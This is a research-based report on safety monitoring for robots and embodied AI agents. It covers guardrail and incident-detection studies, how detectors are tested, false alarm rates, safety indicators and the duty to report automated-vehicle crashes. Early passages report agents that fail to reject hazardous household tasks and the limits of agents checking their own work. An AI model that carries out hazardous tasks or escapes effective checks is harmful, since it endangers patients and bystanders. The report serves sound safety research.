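*SafeAgentBench* (2024) introduced a set of simulated household tasks for testing whether agents built on language models plan safely. Even the best agents it tested struggled to reject hazardous tasks. Using a better language model improved the agents' planning but did little to improve their awareness of danger.

Xiao and colleagues took 250 hazardous tasks from this set, 25 for each of ten hazard types, including fire, electric shock, poisoning, slipping and breakage. GPT-5 controlled the agent. In 107 tasks, no incident occurred because the agent refused or could not finish the task. The other 143 led to incidents. AIR detected all of them and remedied 134.

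The researchers then repeated the experiment with rules that GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5 received a description of the agent and its tools, three rules written by people, and examples of hazardous tasks. Nobody corrected its output.

| | Rules written by people | Rules written by GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 31 | 20 |
| Incidents | 143 | 149 |
| Detected | 143 | 143 |
| Remedied | 134 | 127 |
| Followed by an effective guardrail rule | 138 | 129 |

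GPT-5's rules did nearly as well at detection, missing six incidents. Some rules were too narrow, such as a check for a metal fork in the microwave, which could miss other metal objects. Others were too vague, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which could flag someone heating food. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to review such rules. They don't report the number of false alarms for this version, although false alarms are the most likely result of a vague rule.

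With the rules written by people, AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe tasks that closely resembled the hazardous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. This is a fair test of whether the model recognizes the hazard or merely reacts to the word "microwave", but 50 tasks are too few to establish a low false alarm rate for a fleet that makes 800 deliveries a day.

Writing the remedy in advance also helped. When the researchers removed the prewritten remedy and left the agent to work out its own response, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the average response time rose from 22 seconds to 29.

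The AIR paper tested the guardrail rules by running 100 hazardous tasks three times and letting AIR add or refine rules after each incident. The number of incidents fell from 67 in the first run to 5 in the second and 2 in the third. AIR needed only 11 rules, so each must have covered several tasks on average. But the test contained no safe tasks, so a rule that blocked far too much would have looked just as good.

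### What the results support

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5 can recognise a hazard in a simulated room when someone has already described that hazard, but much weaker evidence that a set of rules would cover the hazards in a real building. People wrote the 31 rules from the benchmark's hazard categories, then tested them on tasks from those categories. A hospital has no such list of its future incidents. If the robot puts a folded blanket over a ventilator's air intake and nobody has written a rule about air intakes, AIR has no rule to check the action against.

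People also judged the outcomes, including whether each remedy was reasonable. This was probably unavoidable, but they could have been lenient. They counted 13 of 15 breakage incidents as remedied, although in those cases a remedy means making the room safe again, not repairing the broken object. That is still useful if someone might step on the pieces.

Hazards are easier to check for and fix in the simulator. An agent there can use its inspection tools to find out whether a television is on. The hospital robot would have to work this out from a camera image, and the power light might be hidden behind a vase. The robot might also be unable to clean up a spill with one arm and a gripper.

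A more basic limit is that the check began only after the action had finished. It took 8.6 seconds on average and the remedy took another 22 seconds, so the coffee would have been in the television for about half a minute. Even an instant check would come too late to prevent the spill, or to keep hot tea off a patient's arm. Detection can only limit further harm, by cutting the power or calling a nurse.

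A blocked fire door is usually less urgent, so a slow check is good enough. If the robot parks once per delivery and makes 20 deliveries a day, the checks would take about three minutes a day. They take up more time for an agent that handles objects all the time. In the experiment, safe tasks took an average of 39.6 seconds with AIR, 1.44 times as long as the 27.4 seconds they took without it.

Xiao and colleagues propose several improvements:

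- **Fast filters:** a simple program decides whether the full check is necessary. The hospital robot could skip it unless its map shows a fire door within three metres.
- **A parallel model:** a smaller, faster model examines the last step while the agent prepares the next one, with a short pause in between.
- **Referral to people:** the agent reports how confident it is, and AIR passes doubtful cases to a person or another checker.

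A filter saves time on safe tasks, but it does not speed up the remaining checks, and any incident it misses never reaches the language model. A model running in parallel could stop a dangerous second step, but not the first. Referral works only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong, so a robot that mistakes disinfectant for water with high confidence would not trigger it.

### When an agent checks its own work

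In AIR, the language model that chose an action also judges the result. If the model misidentifies a bottle's contents as water when choosing an action, it will probably make the same mistake during the check. The check also uses the same observations as the original decision, so it will miss a power strip that was hidden behind a bed.

Self-checking can still work when the agent has the necessary information but failed to use it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks in which many agents perceived a hazard but did not plan around it. Asking such an agent directly whether liquid has landed on an appliance may be enough for it to detect the incident. This would explain how GPT-5 could pour the coffee and then correctly report an incident. Self-checking would not help with a hazard that the model cannot see or has no information about.

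A separate model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In simulation, Chen and colleagues had a separate vision-language model judge the scene and instruction before the robot reached the point of harm. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the hazards to people, but only 73% of the chemical ones. It caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away someone's wallet or ring. It also raised false alarms on 33% of the safe fire-related tasks.

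The judge depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In a comparison of inputs, it caught 83% of hazards when given both the image and the instruction, but 24% when given the image alone. This is a problem in a hospital, where an instruction may sound harmless ("clear the table") and the danger may be visible only in the room.

Separate guards can also have a high detection rate because they block almost everything. *RoboSafe* (2025) compared several guards on SafeAgentBench tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Its own guard uses a different model, which examines the scene before each action and writes a short program to check for danger. The guard also checks the order of actions, such as whether the agent turns off a stove within a few steps of turning it on.

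| Guard | Hazardous tasks completed | Safe tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 96% |
| ThinkSafe, an earlier model-based guard | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

On the hazardous tasks alone, ThinkSafe looks almost as good as RoboSafe, but on a ward it would stop most deliveries. RoboSafe's reported delay of about 0.02 seconds per action includes the time to run the finished program, but probably not the time the model needs to write it.

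*EMBGuard* (2026) trains a guard specifically to detect actions that are dangerous in context, using 15,100 examples, each pairing a scene image with a proposed action. The guard also identifies the type of risk and describes the hazard, which would give a supervisor more information than an alarm alone.

### Making the check earlier

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the parallel-model idea on 438 videos, made with simulation and a video generator, of household robots doing something dangerous. A small model labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, while a yellow label sends the last few frames to a larger model that reasons about them.

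The pair took 3.1 seconds on average, about half the time one large model took in the same comparison, but its warnings were often badly timed. Only 15% came in the best period, between the first visible sign of danger and the last moment for an effective response. Another 25% came before any sign of danger, and 32% of the hazards got no useful warning. GPT-5.1 alone did no better, with 14% in the best period and 38% too early.

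Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, give a formula for how early a warning has to come:

required time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin

If the hospital robot moves at one metre per second and brakes at 0.5 m/s², it takes two seconds to stop. With half a second for reaction and another half second of margin, the warning has to come three seconds before the danger. A monitor that takes 3.1 seconds to produce a result would therefore have to detect the danger in an image from about six seconds before. That may be possible when a robot is rolling towards a wet floor, but a child can reach for a bottle in one second, which is too fast for such a monitor to give enough warning.

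Another approach is to do the slow language processing before the robot starts. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules into small programs. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a list of the two substances, the actions "pour", "transfer" and "mix", a condition on the destination container's contents, and an instruction to block the action. The robot's controller can then run the program before each relevant action without calling a language model.

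Translation then becomes the difficult step. With an untrained translation model, the rate of unsafe events in simulated laboratory tasks was 39.5%. Training the model and correcting its output with fixed rules cut this to 23.8%, which is still far too high for a laboratory. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the best version reproduced the required condition exactly only 23% of the time, although a condition worded differently may sometimes work. The programs also need data on what each container holds. A simulator tracks this, but a real robot may have no way to identify the contents of an unlabelled beaker.

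### Real robots and separate cameras

Several groups have moved from simulation to hardware, mostly with small tests of systems that check for danger before or during a movement. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) use a fixed camera facing a robot arm's workspace. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model decides whether to reject the task. If it accepts the task, it lists pairs to keep apart, such as a coffee cup and the space above a laptop. Software turns each pair into a three-dimensional region that the arm must avoid.

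On the real arm, this method moved the cup safely in all five runs, while ordinary obstacle avoidance did so in only one. With a dripping raw steak, this method succeeded in four of five runs and ordinary obstacle avoidance in one. The system also refused to put a fork in a toaster every time. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few runs. Because the camera takes a single image at the start, the system would not detect a laptop that someone put down later.

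The share of hazards missed also varied by model. In a preliminary comparison using the same method, GPT-6 missed 4% of hazards, GPT-4o 8%, Claude Fable 5.1 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%. GPT-6 cost over four times as much to run as GPT-4o, which the researchers used for the robot tests.

RoboSafe's hardware test was smaller still. Its guard stopped a real arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure of a person. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a mobile robot's safety rules as it drives. When the robot's camera shows a wet-floor sign, for example, a vision-language model marks the area around the sign as unsafe, and the controller keeps the robot out of it. In tests, the system prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason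 about context. It works only if the model recognises the danger before the robot reaches it.

Farooq and colleagues' own results are a reason not to rely on small models. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 34,912 camera frames recorded by real robots moving around people and obstacles. The best setting classified 73% of frames correctly, but labelling every frame "safe" would have scored 72%. No setting recognised more than about 1% of the unsafe frames. Because the models were small and the labels depended mostly on distance, which a laser scanner measures better, the results are weak evidence of how a large model would judge a bottle of disinfectant.

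Apart from the fixed camera facing the arm's workspace, these systems are limited to the robot's own view. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes a commercial system for factories and warehouses that uses cameras mounted on the building to monitor several robots, and slows or stops them when a person enters a protected area. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected a version for forklifts that load trailers. A wall-mounted camera can cover areas that a load hides from the robot, but this system detects people entering zones and does not judge whether an action is dangerous in context.

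None of these tests measures how often a separate model, using a separate camera, catches a dangerous act that a real robot has completed. A hospital could try this first with the fire doors. A corridor camera would send images to a model that has no part in controlling the robot, and staff could park the robot in safe and unsafe places to see which the model flags.

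## How incident detectors are tested

In a staged test, staff cause an incident on purpose, for example by parking a robot across a fire door. Staged tests are realistic, but they take time, and some incidents are too dangerous to stage. Developers therefore also use faster and safer methods, each of which leaves different questions unanswered.

### From recordings to a working ward

Replay is the cheapest and least realistic method. Engineers feed the detector recordings of past deliveries and see which ones it flags. They can run the same thousand deliveries again whenever they change a threshold, so replay is a good way to compare two versions of a detector. But a recording doesn't change in response to the detector. If the detector flags a snagged line, the recorded arm keeps pulling, so replay can't show whether stopping would have kept the needle in. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving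 Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites evidence that the inputs that make a driving system fail can differ between offline and live tests.

In a closed-loop simulation, the machine's actions change what it senses next. Real parts can replace some of the virtual ones. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real software in a virtual world, hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts such as the control computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real vehicle among virtual traffic. A simulator can produce thousands of collisions without hurting anyone, but it includes only the effects its designers modelled. If the simulated drip line is stiffer than a real one, the force rises sooner and the torque monitor seems to respond faster than it really does.

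A system that passes one simulated run may fail a slightly different one. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), common test methods rely on the assumption that an autopilot that passes a manoeuvre from one starting state would also pass from every state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots in its tests lacked the properties that would justify this assumption.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, in simulation or on the real robot. Engineers might freeze the camera image, unplug a torque sensor or delay the robot's messages. This is the most direct test of whether the robot detects that its own monitor has failed. However, it covers only the faults engineers choose to inject, and it doesn't show how often those faults occur in service.

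In a staged contact test, engineers could tape a tube to a dummy's hand, attach a force gauge and let the robot back away. A high-speed camera would show how long the monitor took to raise an alert after the tube went taut. Unlike a simulation, this test includes the arm's actual friction, sensor noise and brakes. But a dummy doesn't flinch, roll over or grab the arm, and staff can stage only the kinds of snag they have thought of.

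Supervised trials involve real patients and unplanned events, with an attendant ready to stop the robot. Stopping the robot protects people but also loses some test results. For example, if the attendant stops it as its elbow nears a drip line, nobody learns whether the monitor would have caught the snag. Engineers can partly answer this by continuing the movement in simulation. Proposed guidance for UN Regulation No. 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that participants in user tests should not all be engineers.

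In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the detector runs during normal service but sends its alarms only to a log. This gives the best estimate of the false alarm rate, because the conditions are real and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the alarms. Because the alarms trigger no response, the test can't show whether the response works, and the robot's existing protections have to stay on.

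### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, as Lambertenghi and colleagues explain, while a harder one leads engineers to work on failures that would never happen. Only 61 of the 235 studies in their review reported more than one kind of measurement from a set that included sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. There is therefore much more evidence that simulated images look right than that simulated and real tests would produce the same result.

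The draft UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to justify their test methods. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes the companion global text, reports that the credibility requirements cover track and road tests as well as simulation. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, which quotes the UN regulation, assessors must judge whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover the foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edge of the operating domain. The tests must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that a large number of test miles is not enough by itself.

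The draft global text requires manufacturers to document their simulator's scope, limits, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any mismatch with reality, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* by London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro. The draft sets no fixed level of realism but calls for quality in proportion to the risk.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set out a similar assessment in more detail. Applied to a simulator of snagged drip lines, the main technical steps would be:

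1. **Define the scope.** The simulator covers tubes of certain widths and stiffness, and arm speeds up to a stated limit.
2. **Trace the data.** The developers record which real tubes and arms they measured, and how they fitted the model to those measurements.
3. **Verify the program.** They check that the code solves its equations correctly, and vary the inputs to find those that affect the result most.
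4. **Validate it against reality.** They run the same snags physically and in simulation, then compare measurements such as the detection rate and the moment of braking. They also have to justify how large a difference they will accept.
5. **Estimate the uncertainty.** They work out how far errors in the data and the model could shift the result, and add a safety margin.

Suppose a monitor flags a snag after 130 milliseconds in simulation, within the limit of 150. When the developers ran 30 snags both in simulation and on the real robot, detection took an average of 25 milliseconds longer on the robot. Adding this delay gives an estimate of 155 milliseconds, so the monitor fails, although it would have passed on the simulated result alone.

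*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that some older UN vehicle rules already accept virtual tests if manufacturers validate them against physical tests at the same facility. The paper's platform links three real vehicles on a test track to a virtual copy of the scene. Tests with the real vehicles show that the system works, but the performance figures come from simulation, and the researchers are still working on a way to measure the gap between the simulated and real tests.

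Outside checks are the weak point of this testing. Under the EU rules, the authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and may run physical tests, but it may not substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on self-reported information, which is especially risky when an outside supplier provides the model. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, similarly warns that safety cases could become "a documentation exercise" without independent assessment.

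Testing would improve if assessors could request tests of situations that the manufacturer left out, as SAE proposes. The scheme that ISO (2026) published in October for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving would also help. The most convincing check would probably be a few physical tests that the assessor chooses after the manufacturer has submitted its simulated predictions, because the manufacturer can't tune a simulator to tests it hasn't seen. The proposed UN guidance would also let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, but this is a much weaker check if they use the manufacturer's own simulator.

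### Measuring a detector

Scoring a detector requires first deciding which runs contained an incident and when it began. According to a University of York blog post on testing automated driving, this "ground truth" is hard to define when nobody has specified the correct behaviour under all conditions. Two reviewers may disagree on whether a tube that briefly went taut was a snag, so they should agree on a definition before they see the detector's output.

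Four measures then describe most of what a hospital needs to know:

- sensitivity = incidents flagged ÷ all incidents
- false alarms per operating hour = false alarms ÷ hours of operation
- precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms
- detection delay = time of the flag − time the incident began

Researchers quote sensitivity most readily. Agia, for example, reports that Sentinel caught more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tests. Average detection delay covers only the incidents that a detector caught, so a detector that misses all the difficult ones can look fast. A safer measure is the share of all incidents flagged within the permitted time, which counts a late flag as a miss.

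False alarms per hour are easier to interpret than a percentage, because a low percentage can still mean frequent alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a driving aid that uses sound to warn of hidden hazards, with limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on the share of short time windows with a false alarm. Those limits produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. These hourly rates are rough estimates, because the test included only about six minutes of hazard-free sound. The figure of 58 per hour comes from six alarms, and one more would have raised it to 68.

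### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 contains an incident. A detector catches 95% of incidents and flags 1% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, the expected results are:

| | Incident | Normal run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 ÷ 1,094, or about 9%. The other 91% of alarms are false, although the detector is right about 99% of normal runs, because there are so many more normal runs than incidents. The general formula is

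precision = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, p the share of runs with an incident, and f the share of normal runs that the detector flags.

The same detector would look excellent in a typical laboratory test. If half of the test runs contain incidents, p is 0.5 and precision rises to 99%. A hospital can't use that figure unless incidents are as common on its wards as in the test.

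Better sensitivity would barely improve precision, which would be only 9.1% even if the detector caught every incident. Cutting the share of normal runs it flags from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise precision to 49%.

The same problem is more extreme in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large operation were linked to a real attack.

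Snagged drip lines are also rarer than 1 in 1,000. At one snag per 20,000 deliveries, a monitor that just meets the requirement of at most one false alarm per 200 deliveries will raise about 100 false alarms for every real snag. The supervisor would see four false alarms a day and a real snag about once every 25 days.

### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

A supervisor can easily handle four alarms a day but may learn to expect each one to be false. Hospitals have dealt with this problem, known as alarm fatigue, for decades. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) cites clinical research in which the share of monitoring alerts that required no action was often above 70%. Staff who received many alarms responded later, overrode more of them and trusted the monitors less.

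*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems. A robot detector with 9% precision would fall within that range, and its alarms would add to those nurses already hear. The paper also cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts, but these are weaker evidence of false alarms because a busy clinician may also override a correct alert.

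These studies involved patient monitors and prescribing software, so the effect on a robot supervisor may differ. A supervisor who can check an alarm by looking at a camera image for five seconds will probably tolerate more false alarms than a nurse who has to walk to a bed. But the supervisor has less information than the nurse. For example, a thin tube may not show up in the image.

False alarms are also a problem when no person is involved. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates how low the false alarm rate must be for a monitor to be worthwhile if each alarm interrupts the robot's task. In one set of tests with the policy OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that tracked the time since the robot last made progress caught 88% of failures. The researchers set its threshold for a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new data was 7.25%. Interrupting the robot would have been worthwhile only at a rate below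 about 1%. Even for a detector that flagged every failure at the first step, the limit would have been about 3%.

The break-even rate for false alarms is based on the cost of completing tasks, but a pulled drip line is much worse than a repeated delivery, so a hospital should accept more false alarms from a torque monitor than that rate suggests. It can reduce the burden on staff by using two thresholds. A strong pull stops the arm and calls a nurse, while a weak one only slows the arm and saves the recording for an engineer to review.

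### How many tests are enough

A detector that raises no false alarms in 50 normal runs may still have a false alarm rate of nearly 6%. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce n clean runs 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

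The AIR experiment recorded no false alarms in 50 safe tasks, but at 95% confidence the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5.8%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs, approximates this limit as 6%. In a fleet that makes 800 deliveries a day, a rate of 5.8% would mean about 46 false alarms daily.

The same formula gives the number of staged incidents a team needs. If the team wants to show with 95% confidence that a detector's sensitivity is at least 99%, a detector with a sensitivity of exactly 99% must have no more than a 5% chance of catching every staged incident. For n incidents, that chance is 0.99ⁿ, so the team needs at least 299 incidents, and the detector must catch them all. If it misses one, the team needs a larger test.

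| Sensitivity to support | Staged incidents, none missed | Staged incidents, one missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to decide in advance how many misses it will allow. If it fixes the detector after a miss, it has a new detector, and the count restarts from zero.

These numbers also hold only if the staged incidents resemble real ones. Pulling the same tube from the same angle 299 times shows mainly that the detector can catch that pull. The team should choose the tube, arm position, speed and load at random, weighting each combination by how often it occurs on the ward. It should also test rare and difficult combinations, but report those results separately. Otherwise, a good overall score could hide that the detector misses every snag when the arm is fully stretched.

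False alarms are much easier to test in the field. To support a rate below 1 in 200, the robots must complete 598 deliveries in a row without a false alarm, which takes the fleet less than a day. Testing sensitivity in the field would mean waiting about 20 years for 299 natural snags. The hospital should therefore measure false alarms on the ward and sensitivity on a test rig.

### Finding what the detector missed

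A test rig can't reveal kinds of incident that nobody thought to stage, and neither can a field test if the detector is the only source of information. If a log shows 40 correct alarms, there may have been 40 incidents or 400. A field test therefore needs a second way to find incidents that doesn't depend on the detector.

Suppose that over several years the torque monitor correctly flags 40 snags. In the same period, nurses report 20 snags, 16 of which the monitor had also flagged, so its estimated sensitivity is 80%. If 40 is 80% of the total, there were about 50 snags, and the monitor missed about 10. The nurses reported four of those, and nobody noticed the other six. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

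The estimate depends on the two sources being independent, and they often aren't. A nurse is more likely to notice a snag if the robot stops and sounds an alarm. Both the monitor and the nurse are also more likely to notice a violent pull. Either effect makes the overlap too large, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Using several sources helps because each misses different events.

| Second source | Likely to find | Likely to miss or distort |
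| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from staff and bystanders | Visible harm, and near misses that frightened someone | Events at night or beside sleeping patients; an alarm may prompt the report |
| External cameras | Falls, blocked doors and collisions in corridors | Events behind curtains or in private rooms; faint pulls |
| Audits of random logs | Quiet failures that nobody noticed at the time | Very rare events, and anything the robot's sensors didn't register |
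| Insurance claims | Costly damage and injuries, including some that appear later | Near misses and minor harm; claims arrive late and some are unfounded |

The Austin school district compiled its list of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses without relying on the cars to detect the violations.

Random audits are a poor way to find rare events. If snags occur once in 20,000 deliveries and reviewers watch 3,000 chosen at random, they have an 86% chance of seeing none, so they would probably find nothing even if the monitor missed every snag. It is more efficient to review a large share of the deliveries where the torque came close to the threshold and a small share of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole fleet. This still won't catch a snag that barely moved the torque reading, so the audit has to include video.

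### Safety performance indicators

After launch, someone has to keep checking that the test results still hold. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company can no longer rely on the claim and has to find out why. A business figure such as deliveries per day is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

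A European Commission presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, which count precursors such as near misses and risky behaviour. A hospital needs both, because injuries are too rare to show a change in risk quickly.

For the torque monitor, the hospital could use indicators such as these:

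| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold for action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor catches at least 99% of snags | Snags found by other sources that the monitor didn't flag | Any miss |
| Staff respond in time | Share of alarms that a person acknowledges within 30 seconds | Below 95% in a month |
| The monitor is working | False alarms across the fleet | Above 8 in a day, or none for two days |

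The lower limit on false alarms is useful because too few can indicate a fault in the detector or its logging. If the fleet normally produces four false alarms a day, the chance of having none on two given days is about 1 in 3,000. It is more likely that an update changed the scores or that alarms are no longer reaching the log.

Counts of snags and false alarms also need a denominator, such as the number of deliveries. For driverless cars, Consumer Reports wants companies to report the distance driven with the automated system on.

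### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of the software. An update to a learned policy can change movements it was not meant to affect, because the same network produces all of them. Japan has told the UN working group that behaviour is hard to reproduce in driving systems built on a single AI model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Engineers may therefore struggle to recreate a failure, let alone show that an update has fixed it.

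After an update, a hospital's supplier could proceed as follows:

1. Replay the full library of recordings through the old and new detectors, and examine every delivery on which they disagree.
2. Repeat the injected faults on the real robot.
3. Repeat the staged incidents, including every type that an earlier version missed.
4. Run the new detector silently beside the old one for several days before it takes over.

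Replay is less useful after the policy changes, because the old recordings contain movements the new policy might not make. The supplier then needs new recordings before it can trust the comparison.

Staged incidents are the slowest part of testing. If each takes five minutes to set up and run, 299 of them take about 25 hours, which is practical once a quarter but not once a week. A supplier that updates its policy weekly could build a rig that pulls the tubes automatically. It could also keep the torque monitor in separate software that policy updates don't change. The old results would then remain partly valid, although faster or jerkier movements under a new policy could still make the torque readings noisier.

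### Testing the remote operator too

Even if a detector passes all these tests, the patient may get no help because the alarm goes to an empty office or the supervisor misreads the image. After the collision in Tallinn, Starship's staff knew the bus had hit their robot but thought the situation looked clear. A test that ended when the alarm reached the office would have counted this case as a success.

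The hospital therefore needs drills that run from the event to the remedy. Staff can tape a tube to a dummy in an empty room, let the robot snag the tube, and record when the tube goes taut, when the monitor flags it, when the supervisor opens the alarm, what the supervisor decides, and when a nurse arrives. These times show where a delay arose. If the nurse takes four minutes to arrive because the alert gave the wrong room, a faster torque monitor won't shorten that delay.

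Supervisors shouldn't know when a drill is coming, since people who expect an alarm answer it sooner. Some drills should take place at night, over a slow network or while the supervisor is busy with another robot. Others should use ambiguous events, such as a patient who is no longer in the camera's view, because recognising harm is harder than acknowledging an alarm. The nurse in charge of the ward needs to know beforehand, so that a drill never takes staff away from a real emergency.

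The test also has to match what the remote person can do. A UK paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four kinds of remote support: switching off the automated system, overseeing a fleet, giving information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and driving it remotely. A supervisor who can only give information can't free a line caught around the robot's elbow, however quickly they respond.

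The same paper raises the possibility of new requirements for how a vehicle behaves when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. This behavior is worth testing even if every drill goes well, because after 20 successful drills the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. In some drills, the supervisor should deliberately leave the alarm unanswered to check that the robot keeps its arm slack and its wheels braked and alerts someone else.

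## When a detected incident must be reported

Suppose the hospital robot snags a drip line, the torque monitor detects it, and a nurse replaces the needle within minutes. The hospital and the manufacturer still have to decide whether to tell an authority. Most reporting rules require less than they seem to, because the duty to report depends partly on what the hospital and the manufacturer know.

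### Three separate duties

A law can require a machine to have the sensors, triggers and connections needed to detect an event. It can require a company to search its data, complaints and repair records for events. Or it can require the company to report the events it knows about.

Each duty can exist without the others. A car's crash recorder may save perfect data that nobody reads. A company may study its data every night without having to tell anyone what it finds. A company with poor sensors and no reviewers can comply with a duty to report while reporting almost nothing, because it detects few incidents.

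### The US Standing General Order

NHTSA's order on automated driving and driver assistance imposes only a duty to report. It covers a crash if the automation was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the system rejects it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are driving.

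A company must report the most serious crashes within five calendar days of receiving notice of them. It must report lesser crashes involving automated driving by the 15th of the following month, so a company that learns of a scraped bollard on 1 June has until 15 July. If the company learns important new facts about a crash it reported under the five-day rule, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

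Until June 2025, companies had one day to report crashes that led to a death or hospital treatment, or that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the reasons for the change. The one-day deadline meant companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly notable crash. These are good reasons, although the last one depends on companies choosing to contact the agency.

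"Notice" includes unverified information from any source. The one exception is a crash that a company knows about only from another company's report, if the company has nothing to add to that report. NHTSA rejected proposals to verify reports before they are submitted because it wants to receive them while the evidence is fresh.

This broad definition still covers only information that reaches the company. After filing, a company has to pass on new information it receives, but NHTSA doesn't require it to look for more. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they have nothing to report. This reduces paperwork, but a month without reports can now mean either that there were no crashes or that a data connection was broken.

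### When the clock doesn't start

On 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at about 72 miles per hour, and two people died. The car's emergency-call system began trying to call about two seconds after the impact. Ford learned of the crash 32 days later, on 4 April, when the NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked about it. A week before the Philadelphia crash, a driver had died in a crash involving another Mach-E in San Antonio. Ford found out about that one nearly two weeks after it happened, from an online forum.

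Ford reported both crashes once it knew about them. Its emergency-call data included whether the air bags and seat belts had deployed, but not whether the automation was on. Ford also collected driving data from its cars, but that data didn't include air bag deployment. Each source had part of the information Ford needed to recognise a reportable crash.

The national figures suggest other companies miss crashes too. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving driver assistance, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Data sent by the car was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports and at most two or three of Ford's.

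These numbers don't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous, because Tesla has more cars with advanced driver assistance on the road and collects more crash data from them, as law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had the necessary equipment, so differences in numbers of cars are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The NTSB concludes that the database probably understates the extent of these crashes.

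### Tesla's late reports

A company that collects a lot of data may still report incidents late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an inquiry into Tesla's reporting, opened on 19 August 2025. The agency had found numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more, though most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of these reports in a single batch and others over time. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

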